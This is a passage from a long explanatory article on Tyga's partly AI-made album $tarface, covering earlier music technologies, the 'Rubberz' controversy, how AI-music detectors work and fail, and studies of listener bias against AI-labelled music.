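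Whether listeners can hear the tool depends on how people use it. Ordinary pitch correction is meant to go unnoticed, and usually does. Tyga's AI parts resemble that use much more than the work of the "real artists" he had in mind, if he meant people like T-Pain, who wanted everyone to hear the software. Duinker argues that Auto-Tune became an instrument in trap because vocalists listen to how it changes their voices and adjust their singing in response. A musician could work similarly with a generator, by playing along with its stranger results or building a song around them. Tyga described something more routine. He wanted a solo "done ASAP" that would sound as if it came from the 1980s.

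Ye, formerly Kanye West, made the same comparison as Tyga in 2025 when he said he used AI "the same way I incorporated Auto-Tune," but he later promised that the album in question would contain no AI, according to The A.V. Club's *Kanye West claims forthcoming album will feature "NO AI"* (2026). Some of his fans defended his use of AI as long as it did not write whole songs, according to The Express Tribune's *Kanye West confirms AI use in Bully album*. *$tarface* would meet that condition by Tyga's account.

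Scholars have also unintentionally given Tyga some support. *In Defense of Auto-Tune* (2011), a post on the sound-studies blog Sounding Out!, objected that critics decided whether a singer had talent before considering the result, and added that recording technology had long shaped what people expect of popular music. Both points apply to anyone who dismisses *$tarface* without listening to it. Pitchfork's news director, Alex Suskind, accepted a version of this argument in his NPR interview. He called an artist's refusal to explain his methods "fairly defensible," but thought Tyga was using it to excuse music he hadn't put much effort into. That criticism is about the album and would still apply if a person had played every note.

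### Closer precedents

Pitch correction is an odd precedent for a synthesizer part and a guitar solo, because both are instrumental and Tyga says he sang the vocals himself. Synthesizers, drum machines and samplers (devices that record a sound and play it back on demand) all let a producer work without some musicians.

| Tool | Who decides the notes | Does someone have to perform? | Does it depend on other people's recordings? |
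|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Tune | Usually the singer | Yes | No |
| Analog synthesizer | Whoever plays or programs it | No, if programmed | No |
| Drum machine | Whoever programs it, apart from preset rhythms | No | Some models do |
| Sampler | The original players, rearranged by the producer | Not again | Usually |
| AI music generator | Usually the program | No | Yes, as training data |

The synthesizer alarmed musicians for much the same reason that AI does. When Barry Manilow toured Britain in January 1982, he used synthesizers for parts that an orchestra had played on his previous tour. On 23 May the Central London branch of the Musicians' Union passed a motion to ban synthesizers, drum machines and any device "capable of recreating the sounds of conventional musical instruments," as MusicRadar quotes it. Members particularly worried about West End theaters, where they pictured technicians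 in the orchestra pit.

It is less clear how far the union as a whole went. MusicRadar, relying on a website about the union's history, reports that a ban was never official policy but that an executive committee passed a resolution for one later that year. Duxson (2022), in *The UK Musicians Union tried to ban synths 40 years ago today*, writes that the union eventually lifted "their ban," which suggests a more formal measure. Either way, the ban failed, and much of the music Tyga was imitating depends on the machines it targeted.

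This is a better precedent for Tyga than Auto-Tune. People feared that a machine would replace players. It did replace some, but it also gave musicians a new sound that listeners now feel nostalgic about. When people complained about the Auto-Tune on "One More Time," Thomas Bangalter of Daft Punk recalled that French musicians had tried to ban the synthesizer in the late 1970s. He said they had failed to see that people could use such tools in new ways "instead of just for replacing the instruments that came before." His defense doesn't fit Tyga's synthesizer parts well, and it fits the guitar solo even less, because both were meant to reproduce something old.

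Drum machines are a closer comparison. The Linn LM-1, which Prince used on *Purple Rain*, played back recordings of real drum hits, so a producer could have a drummer's sound without a drummer. Someone still had to decide where each hit went, though some older rhythm boxes played a preset beat at the push of a button.

Manufacturers first sold samplers partly as a way to save money on session musicians. Duinker, citing the hip-hop scholar Tricia Rose, writes that studios used them to lift parts from existing recordings and preferred to hide the source. Hip-hop producers instead drew attention to the borrowed recordings. Taylor told Sillitoe that all the drums on "Believe" were samples too, some from his own collection and some from sample CDs. The drums are the closest thing on that record to Tyga's guitar solo, much closer than the famous vocal effect, though Taylor layered and reshaped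 them heavily.

Sampling also led to a dispute over the use of other people's recordings, and American court rulings eventually meant that producers usually had to pay. In the 1980s many producers sampled without asking. In 1991 a federal judge in New York ruled against the rapper Biz Markie, who had used part of Gilbert O'Sullivan's "Alone Again (Naturally)" without permission. The judge opened his ruling with "Thou shalt not steal," and after that record companies generally insisted on clearance, which is permission from the owners of both the composition and the recording, usually for a fee. In 2005 a federal appeals court applied the rule to about two seconds of a Funkadelic guitar solo that a producer had slowed down and looped, writing, "Get a license or do not sample." Another appeals court disagreed in 2016, in a case over a fraction of a second of brass on Madonna's "Vogue," so the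 law on very short samples is still unsettled.

A producer can clear a sample because it comes from a particular recording with a known owner. A generated solo may draw a little on thousands of guitarists without recognizably copying any of them, so there is no obvious person to ask for permission. It is hard to see how a producer could clear a single solo the same way, although a developer can pay for recordings before training on them.

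Musicians had a similar fight in the 1940s over being displaced by their own records. *Sound Work* (2013) covers two recording bans by the American Federation of Musicians, which argued that records on the radio and in jukeboxes were taking work from live performers. Its members could stop making records for a while, but musicians whose work is already in a generator's training data have no equivalent way to withdraw it.

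### What is left of the argument

Tyga's comparison to Auto-Tune is a good answer to the charge of cheating. People said that Auto-Tune let the untalented pass as talented, which now looks like a poor reason to dismiss T-Pain. It is just as poor a reason to dismiss a singer for using a generated keyboard line. Tyga may also be right that listeners will get used to AI, but people can get used to things that are unfair to someone else.

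Comparing AI to Auto-Tune doesn't answer SZA's objection or a guitarist's, because Auto-Tune became normal without using other singers' recordings or replacing the singer. Sampling is a relevant precedent, but it only partly helps Tyga. Hip-hop producers won the argument that sampling was a real art, but they still had to pay for the samples.

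## Whether anyone can tell that a part was made by AI

Suspicion about *$tarface* began with Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz," which came out eight weeks earlier. Outsiders worked out most of what had happened with that song before Fenix Flexin admitted anything, although their best early clue was a file name, not anything they heard in the music.

### The "Rubberz" case

Listeners had doubts about "Rubberz" even before its release. Fenix Flexin normally raps, but on this song he appears to sing in a British accent, a little like Morrissey of the Smiths. Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin Denies Viral Song "Rubberz" Is AI-Generated* (2026) reports that when an interviewer asked him on 2 June whether the previews were AI, he said he could understand why people thought so and that he had grown up with his father playing this kind of music. He didn't deny it then, but he soon did. The song came out on 5 June,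 and XXL's *Fenix Flexin’s Viral Song ‘Rubberz’ Has People Convinced It’s AI* quoted his denial, "No sir."

In late July the hip-hop producer Medasin posted videos arguing that "Rubberz" came from Treblo. An audio file for the song had "Sonauto" in its name, which was what Treblo was called until two days before the song came out (Catlin, 2026, *Is This Song of the Summer Actually Made With AI?*). Medasin also showed that Treblo could easily produce a similar voice and that its output kept repeating themes from the song's lyrics. Fenix Flexin responded by posting the song's stems. Medasin replied that anyone can get stems by running a finished song through a separator, and Fenix Flexin deleted the ones he had posted.

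Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" climbed to number 58 on the Billboard Hot 100. On 3 August Treblo released a tool that estimates whether a track came from its own generator. Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026) describes uploading the song and getting the result "Very likely Treblo." Treblo's Ryan Tremblay said that "someone appears to have used our model."

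Fenix Flexin stopped denying that he had used AI on 7 August, the day after Tyga's VIBE interview. The Verge's *Fenix Flexin isn’t even denying using AI to make ‘Rubberz’ anymore* reports that he was replying to an Instagram comment about Tyga's admission. He wrote that he had never denied using AI, had only said it had "nun to do with the recording process," and hadn't known what the app was until they mixed the song. Catlin (2026), in *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer*, treats this as an admission after months of denial, which is fair given the "No sir."

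Treblo almost certainly supplied a large part of "Rubberz," quite possibly including the lead vocal. The Fader called "Rubberz" the first "fully AI-generated" song to reach the Hot 100, but the evidence doesn't establish that AI made all of it. Fenix Flexin conceded that AI was involved but didn't say how much of the song it supplied. Even Medasin, who was "100% certain" about the stems, thought they included Fenix Flexin's real voice layered under Treblo's output. Some audio probably passed through the program, judging by the file name, and the tool's rating supports that, but neither rules out added human vocals.

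### Traces, watermarks and records

The most common way to detect generated music is to look for faint marks that the decoder leaves as it turns a generator's codes into sound. A decoder usually works in stages, each of which multiplies the number of values per second. If the last stage turns 4,000 values a second into 32,000, it fills in seven new values for every old one, and it does so slightly unevenly. The unevenness repeats 4,000 times a second, which adds faint peaks to the frequency spectrum at 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 and 16,000 Hz.

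Each earlier stage adds its own peaks, and together they form a pattern that depends on the decoder's design. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026) report in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* that the peaks stay in the same places even when developers train the same design on different music. They describe a simple detector from the French streaming service Deezer that averages the spectrum over the whole track. Averaging blurs the music together, while the peaks stand out because they stay fixed. The detector then subtracts the smooth background and compares what remains between 5,000 and 16,000 Hz with the patterns it has learned.

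This method needs examples from each decoder. *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, 2025) trained detectors on one decoder at a time and tested them on the others. The detectors usually worked on different quality settings of the same decoder but caught almost nothing from a different family of decoders. Quicksilver, a browser extension that checks songs as they play, looks mainly for traces of Suno and Udio, according to the University of Chicago's *Is that song AI-generated?* It might well miss a song from a less common generator.

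A decoder trace also doesn't show who wrote or played the music. Afchar and colleagues made their "AI" examples by passing real songs through decoders, so their detector learned to flag human performances that had been through one. On an album like *$tarface*, a detector might correctly find traces of a generator in a real guitarist's solo if a producer had run the solo through Suno's newer stem extraction.

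A watermark is a pattern, too faint for people to hear, that the developer adds to the output. Google DeepMind watermarks music from Lyria. Software designed to detect the pattern can check for it with much less guesswork than a search for accidental traces. But this only works if the developer adds a watermark and lets other people check for it. Someone running an open model can often switch watermarking off, and heavy editing can damage the watermark. Afchar and colleagues suggest that watermarks could stop most ordinary users from passing off generated music as human-made, but call the technique "far from flawless."

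A company could also keep a copy of everything its program produces and search for a match, much as Shazam identifies a song from a few seconds of audio. A match could reveal which account made the part, when, and from what prompt, which a detector can't. This requires the company to have kept the files and be willing to search them, and somebody has to ask the right company. A short solo buried under drums and vocals would also be harder to match than a whole song. Treblo's public tool analyzes only the audio and doesn't search for matches in this way. Tremblay's phrase "appears to have used" suggests that he was relying on the tool and not on customer records.

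### What happens when someone edits the audio

Detectors do very well on unaltered files. Afchar and colleagues started with 25,000 real songs, passed each through nine versions of four decoding systems, and trained a small neural network to tell the copies from the originals. The network was right 99.8% of the time on songs it hadn't seen. It also flagged 99.9% of 2,500 snippets from 50 tracks that MusicGen generated from text.

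They then made some ordinary changes to the audio. The table gives results for the best-quality setting of EnCodec, the type of codec that MusicGen uses.

| Change to the audio | Decoded music caught | Real music recognized |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Reverb | 95.9% | 99.7% |
| Equalization | 95.1% | 99.7% |
| Time stretch, up to 20% either way | 72.5% | 99.4% |
| White noise | 23.0% | 99.9% |
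| MP3 at 64 kbps | 7.0% | 99.3% |
| Pitch shift, up to two semitones | 1.2% | 99.4% |
| AAC at 64 kbps | 0.8% | 99.7% |

Editing a file can make the network miss AI music, but it rarely makes it label real music as AI. The network seems to detect known traces of AI and label everything else as real. Further training on the edited files restored most of the accuracy, but the researchers warn that "there will always be an unseen manipulation." They compare the work to updating antivirus software.

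Newer detectors handle compression much better. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven detectors on a collection of 361,166 tracks that includes music from ten generators. Several of the best missed under 1% of AI tracks after MP3 compression. After changes to pitch or timing, most of the strong detectors missed between 4% and 20%. The paper's version of the Deezer method, which depends on peaks being in exactly the right place, missed 93.6%.

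Producers often make this kind of change without meaning to hide anything. A producer might speed up a generated solo by 0.8% to bring it from 127 to 128 beats per minute. That would move a peak from 8,000 Hz to 8,063 Hz, away from the frequency the detector checks. Most editing software can change the tempo without changing the pitch, which interferes less with detection because it leaves the peaks roughly where they were.

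Dugelay and colleagues designed a detector to recognize AI music even after someone changes its speed. Speeding up a recording multiplies every frequency by the same number, which moves the whole pattern sideways on a logarithmic scale without changing its shape. The detector therefore slides a template along the spectrum until it fits. They tested it on music from Suno v5 at between 0.7 and 1.4 times normal speed, using the F1 score, which combines how many AI tracks a detector finds with how many of its flags are right and has a maximum of 1. The older Deezer method's score fell from 0.998 to 0.008. The new detector scored 0.986 after training on speed-changed music, and could also estimate the size of the speed change. It scored only 0.279 on pitch-shifted Suno music.

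Afchar and colleagues tested added reverb, which imitates a room, but they didn't test re-recording a part by playing it through a speaker into a microphone. Guitar speakers reproduce little above 5,000 or 6,000 Hz, roughly where the Deezer method starts looking, so playing a part through a guitar amplifier might remove most of the evidence. If a guitarist learns a generated solo and plays it, the recording has no decoder trace. The same is true of a synthesizer line that a producer exports as MIDI and plays on a real keyboard.

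The notes may still provide clues. Liu and colleagues found AI-generated guitar phrases that go beyond the range of the fretboard, and piano passages with more than ten notes at once. But a producer can also get more than ten notes at once by layering recordings of real piano, and would probably reject a guitar solo that sounded impossible.

### One generated part under a real voice

Most of these tests treat a song as either all human or all AI, but Tyga describes *$tarface* as a mixture. Three studies from the summer and fall of 2026 looked at mixtures. The closest to his case is *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music*, by Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues at Deezer (2026). They split 150 songs into vocals and accompaniment, passed one, both or neither through EnCodec, and mixed them again at various volumes.

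When a real voice sang over a decoded accompaniment, an ordinary detector labeled at least 97% of the tracks as AI, even with the accompaniment turned well down. It flagged only 55% when the voice was the decoded part and the volumes were normal. The researchers think this is because accompaniments usually contain percussion, which dominates the high frequencies that the detector analyzes. If such a detector labeled a *$tarface* song as AI, that would therefore be no evidence against Tyga's claim that he sang it.

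Separating the vocals and testing them alone works badly, because separation spreads the traces across every stem. When a real voice was mixed with a decoded accompaniment, this method wrongly labeled the voice as AI 94.7% of the time. Rigaud and colleagues cut that error by running the detector on the full mix and checking whether its score rose and fell with the loudness of each part. The resulting error rate of 26.2% is still far too high to justify accusing a singer.

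Tyga says that AI supplied only parts of the accompaniment, so it also matters how much of the sound they account for. Garcia de la Cruz, López-Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *How Much AI Is in This Track?*, measured this as a share of the energy in the mix:

α = Σ RMS² of the AI stems / Σ RMS² of all stems

RMS is the average strength of a stem's signal. Suppose drums, bass and keyboards play at equal strength through a three-minute song, and a generated guitar solo joins them at the same strength for 15 seconds. α is 25% during the solo but under 3% over the whole song.

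The researchers made 21,212 such mixtures from 240 songs. An ordinary detector, which scores tracks from 0 for human to 1 for AI, typically gave about 0.05 when AI supplied less than half of the energy. It reached about 0.97 only when AI supplied more than 90%. A second network, which they trained to estimate AI's share directly, was off by an average of 7.6 percentage points on songs it hadn't been trained on. A score for the whole song will therefore probably miss a generated solo, so it is better to test the solo by itself.

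How easily AI can be detected also depends on the instrument. Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues found that guitar and drums were the easiest to detect, while vocals were difficult and bass was nearly impossible. Namballa, Rigaud and Hennequin (2026) got a similar result in *A Stem-Agnostic Approach to Hybrid AI Music Detection*, using a single program that can check any stem. The program maps how likely each part of the spectrum is to contain AI sound at each moment, then compares that map with where the chosen instrument is loudest. It worked well on vocals, drums and guitar, but did no better than chance on bass.

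This program couldn't check Tyga's claim that AI supplied just some of the synths. Common separation software puts synthesizers in a stem called "other," along with everything else that lacks its own stem. If a song has one AI-generated keyboard line and one from a vintage synthesizer, both end up in that stem, and the program can only label the stem as a whole.

All three studies used real stems that had been through a codec, not parts generated by Suno or Treblo. This lets researchers compare the same performance with and without decoder traces, but commercial generators may leave different traces. The mixtures also lacked the effects and mastering of a commercial release, so detection would probably be less accurate on a finished album.

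### How often a positive result is wrong

A detector with impressive accuracy can still be wrong about many of the songs it flags. Suppose it catches 99% of AI tracks and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, and someone runs it on 10,000 tracks. If a tenth of them are AI, it correctly flags 990 and wrongly flags 90, so about 92% of its flags are right. If only one in a hundred is AI, it correctly flags 99 and wrongly flags 99, and a flag is no better than a coin toss. In general:

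share of flags that are right = c × p / (c × p + f × (1 − p))

Here c is the share of AI tracks that the detector catches, f is the share of human tracks it wrongly flags, and p is the share of all tracks that are AI.

The 1% is only an example, and the real rate can vary greatly with the music. Liu and colleagues ran their detectors on 8,672 human tracks musicians had uploaded before 2010, years before programs like Suno existed. Their version of the Deezer method wrongly flagged 5.6%. A neural network called AST, which had been almost perfect on the main test, wrongly flagged 20.2%, and several others that had also done very well flagged more than 40%. They had probably learned what the human music in their training set sounded like, so they flagged unfamiliar human music as AI. The table uses some of these rates and assumes the detector still catches 99% of AI tracks.

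| Human tracks wrongly flagged | Flags that are right if 10% of tracks are AI | Flags that are right if 1% are AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 1% | 92% | 50% |
| 5.6% | 66% | 15% |
| 20.2% | 35% | 5% |

Reports differ on how often Treblo's tool wrongly flags a song as made with Treblo. Stereogum quotes the company as saying less than one in 10,000, while The Verge's article *Sure seems like Fenix Flexin used AI music generator Treblo* gives less than one in 1,000. The difference would matter when scanning a whole streaming catalog. If one song in 1,000 came from Treblo and the tool caught them all, about 91% of its flags would be right with an error rate of one in 10,000, but only half with a rate of one in 1,000. The difference hardly matters for "Rubberz," because the file name had already made Treblo the likely source.

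### Whether people can hear it

Fans suspected that both "Rubberz" and *$tarface* used AI before either artist admitted it, but this is weak evidence that listeners can hear the difference. Correct accusations are easy to remember, while false ones don't lead to a confession and AI parts that nobody notices don't get reported.

Listeners do worse in controlled tests. In the best-known one, a 2025 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries commissioned by Deezer, 97% couldn't tell wholly AI-generated music from human music. That figure presumably counts anyone who made at least one mistake over several songs, since somebody guessing about a single song would be right half the time. Professional musicians did only slightly better than chance in research by the University of Chicago team behind Quicksilver.

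People are better at spotting AI music when they have something to compare it with. *Echoes of Humanity* (2025) describes a blind test in which listeners heard one human song and one from Suno and had to pick out the AI one. They were more reliable when the two songs were similar, and they often based their decision on the vocals. Afchar and colleagues noticed that their decoded copies were often recognizable next to the original but much harder to spot alone. Someone listening to *$tarface* has no human-played version of the solo for comparison, and can't use the vocals as a clue either if Tyga really sang them.

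These tests used whole songs, and a single AI part in a mix is probably even harder to detect. They also cover only a small selection of what the programs can produce, a weakness that the *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) points out. The survey adds that music can pass for human-made without being good.

### What a detector could show about *$tarface*

The published detector result for *$tarface* comes from Tremblay, who attributed most of the tracks to Treblo. Gazetteer SF's "medium confidence" result for the opening song was weaker than the "high confidence" The Verge reported for "Rubberz."

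If Tremblay's result is right, it suggests that Tyga used more AI than he has described. In experiments by Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues, a detector seldom gave a whole song a high score until AI supplied well over half of the sound, so a few synth parts and a guitar solo shouldn't normally be enough to get most of an album flagged. This inference is weak because Treblo's tool may be more sensitive to small amounts of its own audio than the detector in that study. AI-generated drums could also raise the score a lot, though Tyga has never mentioned using any.

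The ten songs also aren't independent tests, because if the tool mistakes a vintage synthesizer or mixing effect for a trace of Treblo, it could make the same mistake on every song that uses it. Running the tool on 1980s records with similar synthesizers, and on new human recordings that imitate them, would be a good way to check. Treblo released the tool as open source, so anyone can try this.

A negative result would be even weaker evidence, because Treblo's tool can't recognize Suno's output and any detector could miss a part that someone had pitch-shifted or replayed. The best test would use the original session files, from before mixing and compression, and would check the guitar and each synthesizer separately. Even then, a detector could show only that a part had probably passed through a generator, not whether somebody on Tyga's team had played or hummed the tune first.

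## How critics, artists and listeners judged the album

Nobody outside Tyga's team knows which parts of *$tarface* came from an AI generator, so people who judged the album after 6 August were reacting partly to what they heard and partly to what they imagined AI had done. The two are hard to tell apart even in the most detailed review.

### The Pitchfork review

Drew Millard reviewed the album for Pitchfork within a week of the VIBE interview and gave it 0.0 out of 10. Cowen quotes him as calling it a "piece of shit" and reports that he compared hearing it to being inside a film by David Cronenberg, who directed *The Fly* and other body horror films. TMZ's *Tyga's $TARFACE Album Gets Rare 0/10 Pitchfork Rating For Using A.I.* (2026), which misnames him as Drew Miller, also quotes him as calling the record "smug and complacent and depressing" and saying that "its very existence has made the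 world a worse place." Millard later wrote on X, "Tyga, you really earned it."

Some of Millard's complaints are about the music and would apply however Tyga had made it. *For første gang i 20 år* (Nygaard, 2026), an article in the Danish newspaper B.T., reports that the music sounded to Millard like 1980s synth-pop and disco thrown together by someone who had apparently never bothered to listen to a record in either style. Millard also objected to a fake British accent on one song.

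Other complaints are about AI or hint at it. Millard called the album "slop pop" ("slop" is slang for careless AI output) and compared it with Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz." He also wrote that Tyga sang a chorus with no sign of human breath. He seems to be alleging that a program did the singing, but the missing breaths are weak evidence, because engineers often cut them out of pop vocals.

"I'm not saying the record is A.I.-generated," Millard wrote, but he said he had generated a song that sounded exactly like *$tarface*, or would have if the album had included a song about a critic trying to review Tyga. If a critic can get much the same result from a prompt, it is fair to ask what Tyga's three months in the studio added. But the resemblance is weak evidence of how Tyga made the album, since a generator can imitate a generic 1980s-style record just as easily if people played every note of it.

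Press reports made the review sound more focused on AI than these quotations do. TMZ wrote in its headline that Pitchfork gave the album a zero "for using A.I.," and Nygaard calls AI the main criticism. The complaints about pastiche and the accent would have been enough for a bad review, but less clearly for a zero.

In his NPR interview, the host asked Suskind, Pitchfork's news director, whether the score was a statement or something the magazine had arrived at mathematically. Suskind said it was probably "a little bit of column A, column B," according to Interlochen Public Radio's transcript, and called a 0.0 "a bit of a statement" about the album and what it represents at the moment. He doesn't work on reviews and said he couldn't speak to the score exactly, so this is an informed colleague's guess about Millard's reasons. His own first impression was that the song "Affection" sounded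 like "bad video game music."

Reports differ on how long it had been since Pitchfork's last zero because they count different things. Cowen gives 19 years, counting from *This Is Next*, a 2007 compilation by various artists. The last new album by a single artist to get a zero before *$tarface* was *Shine On*, by the Australian rock band Jet, in 2006. Pitchfork wrote a review of Tyga's album, but for Jet's it posted only a video of an ape urinating into its own mouth.

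### Doja Cat's remark and Tyga's replies

Doja Cat brought up the album unprompted on a livestream, saying, "Tyga is a penis for making an AI album." Complex's *Doja Cat Declares Tyga 'a Penis' for Making AI-Assisted, Critically Panned Album* notes that she already had a grievance against AI. In June, people took songs circulating online for leaked recordings of hers, and she told fans that all of them were AI and "None of it is me."

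Her complaint about those songs differs from her complaint about Tyga. Somebody had apparently used AI to put her name to music she had nothing to do with, whereas Tyga was releasing music under his own alter ego and says he sang it himself. She also called *$tarface* "an AI album" without saying how much AI she thought was on it. Tyga says that is wrong, and he went on *TMZ Live* to dispute descriptions like that.

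Tyga first appeared to respond to Pitchfork on Instagram, where he quoted a 2008 verse by Ye. On *TMZ Live* he joked that he wasn't sure what Pitchfork was and knew only that "the devil uses a pitchfork." TMZ reported that when the host played him Doja Cat's remark, he laughed and said he loved her but "she made a demonic album."

Tyga answered the charge that a machine had made the record by restating what he had done himself, but he didn't defend the tunes, the singing or the accent against Millard's criticism. He told VIBE that people would either like the album or not, so he may have seen no point in arguing about taste.

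### Kinder reviews

The most favorable notice is Apple Music's album description, which says Tyga pulls off the character "with a good deal of panache" and approves of the move from bouncy West Coast beats to synthesizers and moody melodies. But Apple makes money when people play the album, and streaming services seldom criticize the records they carry, so the description is more an introduction to the album than a review.

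Ratings Game Music's review is more useful because it came out on release day and its writer had no reason to flatter anyone. It gave the album a D-, but its ten song scores average exactly 3 out of 5. That is 60%, a D- in many American schools, so the grade indicates middling songs rather than terrible ones. The reviewer called "Gave U Racks" the best song on the album but gave it a 4, lower than the 4.5 for "Affection".

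The reviewer's main problem was Tyga's singing, which ranged from cautious to "flat-out bad" and reminded him of karaoke. He thought Tyga lacked the voice for this kind of music, unlike Tory Lanez, whose *Alone at Prom* is another 1980s-style album by a rapper with an alter ego. But he liked the melodies, found the production both nostalgic and fresh, and called the album "one of the boldest swings" of Tyga's career. Although he wanted to forget the experience of listening to it, he also wanted more artists to take such chances.

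The newsletter writer Eric Diep said he heard *$tarface* while exhausted on the drive home from Oregon to Texas, and enjoyed it enough to play it again. He called it "pretty hollow in its substance" and "mindless," by which he meant music he could leave on in the background or repeat without analyzing it. He also admitted that Cyndi Lauper, Madonna or Prince could have given him the same comfort.

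Diep had spent half an hour in the desert feeling grateful for the album, but learning about the AI soured the experience. He wrote that using a program to get synths and a solo faster than by paying a musician "already makes the music feel disingenuous," and that it undermined Tyga's talk of complete creative freedom. He still recommended the album, as "the first AI slop album of the year." Millard also used the word "slop."

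### Before and after the admission

Ratings Game Music's release-day review and Millard's Pitchfork review largely agree about the singing but disagree about the production. Ratings Game Music, writing before the admission, thought the synthesizers were the album's main strength, while Millard, writing after it, thought they sounded like the work of someone who didn't know the style. Learning about the AI may have spoiled the part of the record that AI had supplied.

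There are too few reviews to support that. Nobody reviewed the album twice, so the comparison is between two writers with different tastes at publications with different standards. Millard might have hated it on 31 July. A D- also could not have fallen much lower. The controversy may have affected who reviewed the album, since an angry review of a record in the news will find more readers than a mild review of one that isn't.

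The date also doesn't reliably separate people who knew about the AI from people who didn't. Fans had been suspicious since "Lavish," so some early listeners already believed that AI had made the music. Ratings Game Music's reviewer didn't mention AI but wrote that Tyga "sounds like a fragile robot" on "Time Is Currency." On release day this was just an insult, but after the admission a reader could easily take it for a clue about the AI.

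Diep comes closest to a before-and-after comparison, because he describes how he felt about the same album at different times. He probably first heard it before 6 August, though he doesn't say so. But he wrote his account afterward, when he knew he had enjoyed something other people were mocking, and his tiredness on the road may explain his enjoyment as much as his ignorance of the AI does.

A week before the admission, Tyga had told People, "Everything that we used was stuff that they used in the '80s," as quoted by TMZ. Taken literally, that contradicts what he told VIBE. He may have been speaking loosely, since he went on to say only that they had used "a lot of the original hardware." He wasn't talking about AI in the quoted passage, but it is the closest published statement to the denial that Suskind remembered. Anyone who had believed it learned on 6 August that Tyga had used AI and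 had given a misleading description of his equipment. Some of the anger may have been about the misleading description, but the reviews don't show how much.

### What changes when listeners believe AI was involved

Psychologists can separate these things by playing people the same music and changing only what they say about who made it. Wu and Holmes (2026) did this in *Is there a “mind” behind the music?* with 300 American adults and eight one-minute piano clips, four composed by people and four by a program. While each clip played, a label read "Composer: Human" or "Composer: AI", and it was wrong half the time.

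Wu and Holmes measured whether the music made people imagine a story, which many listeners do even without lyrics. Listeners imagined one for 57% of the clips labeled human and 50% of those labeled AI. Their ratings of how engaging the story was, on a scale from 1 to 6, averaged 3.42 for the human label and 3.23 for the AI label. That gap is about a sixth of a standard deviation, which is small compared with how much the listeners varied. Ratings of how enjoyable and moving the music was followed a similar pattern. Whether a human or AI had actually composed the clip made no clear difference.

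If a label has only that much effect, it can't make a decent album seem like the worst in two decades. But the people in the experiment were rating anonymous piano music and had no stake in it, unlike listeners who had spent the summer arguing about "Rubberz."

Showing which of two labels caused a gap in ratings also requires a comparison with unlabelled music. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) describes an experiment that included a third group, which heard music without a label. Average liking was 3.15 among people who thought the music came from soundtracks, 2.87 among those who thought AI had made it, and 2.89 in the unlabelled group. The gap came mostly from the soundtrack label raising the score, as the AI label barely lowered it. The label had no significant effect on how emotionally intense people found the music.

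If that result applies to *$tarface*, the July interviews about vintage hardware may have mattered more than the word "AI." Those interviews gave listeners a flattering account of where the sounds came from, and the VIBE interview undermined at least part of it.

#### Whether synth-pop gets off lightly

The effect of an AI label also depends on the kind of music. In *AI composer bias*, telling people that AI had composed a piece lowered their ratings of classical music but had no effect on their ratings of electronic music. The researchers suspected that listeners didn't mind because electronic music already sounds artificial. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a mini-review, draws a similar conclusion. The label seems to lower ratings more when people expect the work to be human and expressive.

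Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) ran two experiments on German speakers for *When Music is Made by AI*. In the first, 425 people listened to electronic dance music, and those who were told that AI had made it rated it no lower than those who weren't. In the second, 1,248 regular listeners of pop and dance music heard either human or AI songs, and only some were told which. Those who weren't told slightly preferred the AI songs and were willing to pay as much for them as for the human ones. Telling listeners that a song was made by AI reduced both their wish to hear it again and the amount they would pay. The researchers' summary, *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026), adds that pop listeners accounted for most of this drop.

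Not every study of pop finds that listeners penalize songs they believe are AI-generated. *An “AI” label fails to trigger negative bias* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a study in Singapore in which every song was AI-generated. People who believed the songs were AI-generated reported more happiness, interest, awe and energy than people who believed they were human-composed. The place, the songs or the questions might explain why this result differs from others, but it is a good reason not to assume the penalty is universal.

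*$tarface* is electronic-sounding pop, so these results suggest a modest penalty at most. The guitar solo might fare worse than the synthesizers, because people see a solo as a display of feeling and skill. No experiment seems to have compared the two.

#### Liking a song and admitting it

Experiments have found a reaction similar to Diep's mixture of enjoyment and embarrassment. *Liking Without Endorsing* reports three experiments in which people expected to enjoy AI music less than human music, but the difference mostly disappeared once they listened. They were still less willing to replay or share the AI music. University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026) reports that 88% of participants preferred human-made music in the abstract. That preference disappeared within 60 seconds of listening, but participants remained 15–25% less willing to endorse a song they believed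 was AI.

Joshua Poe, one of the two researchers, said that people like the music but "just don't want to be seen liking it." That explains reluctance to share a song better than reluctance to replay one, which people can do alone. Some listeners may themselves feel uneasy about the music, as Diep did.

People can enjoy an album without endorsing it, so public reactions to *$tarface* may not reflect private ones. Someone who liked the album in early August had good reason to keep quiet about it by mid-August.

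#### Whether partial use counts

These experiments mostly compare music by a person with music by AI, and Wu and Holmes leave music made by both to future research. Tyga's defense depends on the difference between music AI made and music it helped make, because he says AI only helped.

*Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI* (Carnevale, 2026) describes the experiment closest to Tyga's situation, which Carnevale ran with Anand Benegal and Lynne Vincent. Participants all heard the same short piece of music, which they were told came from an upcoming video game. Some were told that the Oscar-winning film composer Hans Zimmer had written it, and others that a first-year music student had. In each group, some were also told that the composer had worked "in collaboration with AI technology."

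That phrase damaged both composers' reputations despite Zimmer's fame, although people assumed he had relied on AI less than the student had. Tyga was counting on his reputation to protect him when he pointed to his 15 years of hits. If the result applies to him, those hits might persuade people that he did most of the work himself, but they wouldn't stop people from thinking less of him. Carnevale doesn't say how far the composers' reputations fell, and the researchers never varied how much AI the composer had used, so the experiment can't show whether people would forgive using AI for a few synth parts.

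In a second experiment, about an advertising employee, admitting to AI use hurt the employee's reputation, and claiming to have avoided AI helped no more than saying nothing. On that evidence, Tyga's silence before the VIBE interview was sensible if he cared only about his reputation. The experiment didn't test what happens when someone talks up old equipment and then admits to using AI a week later.

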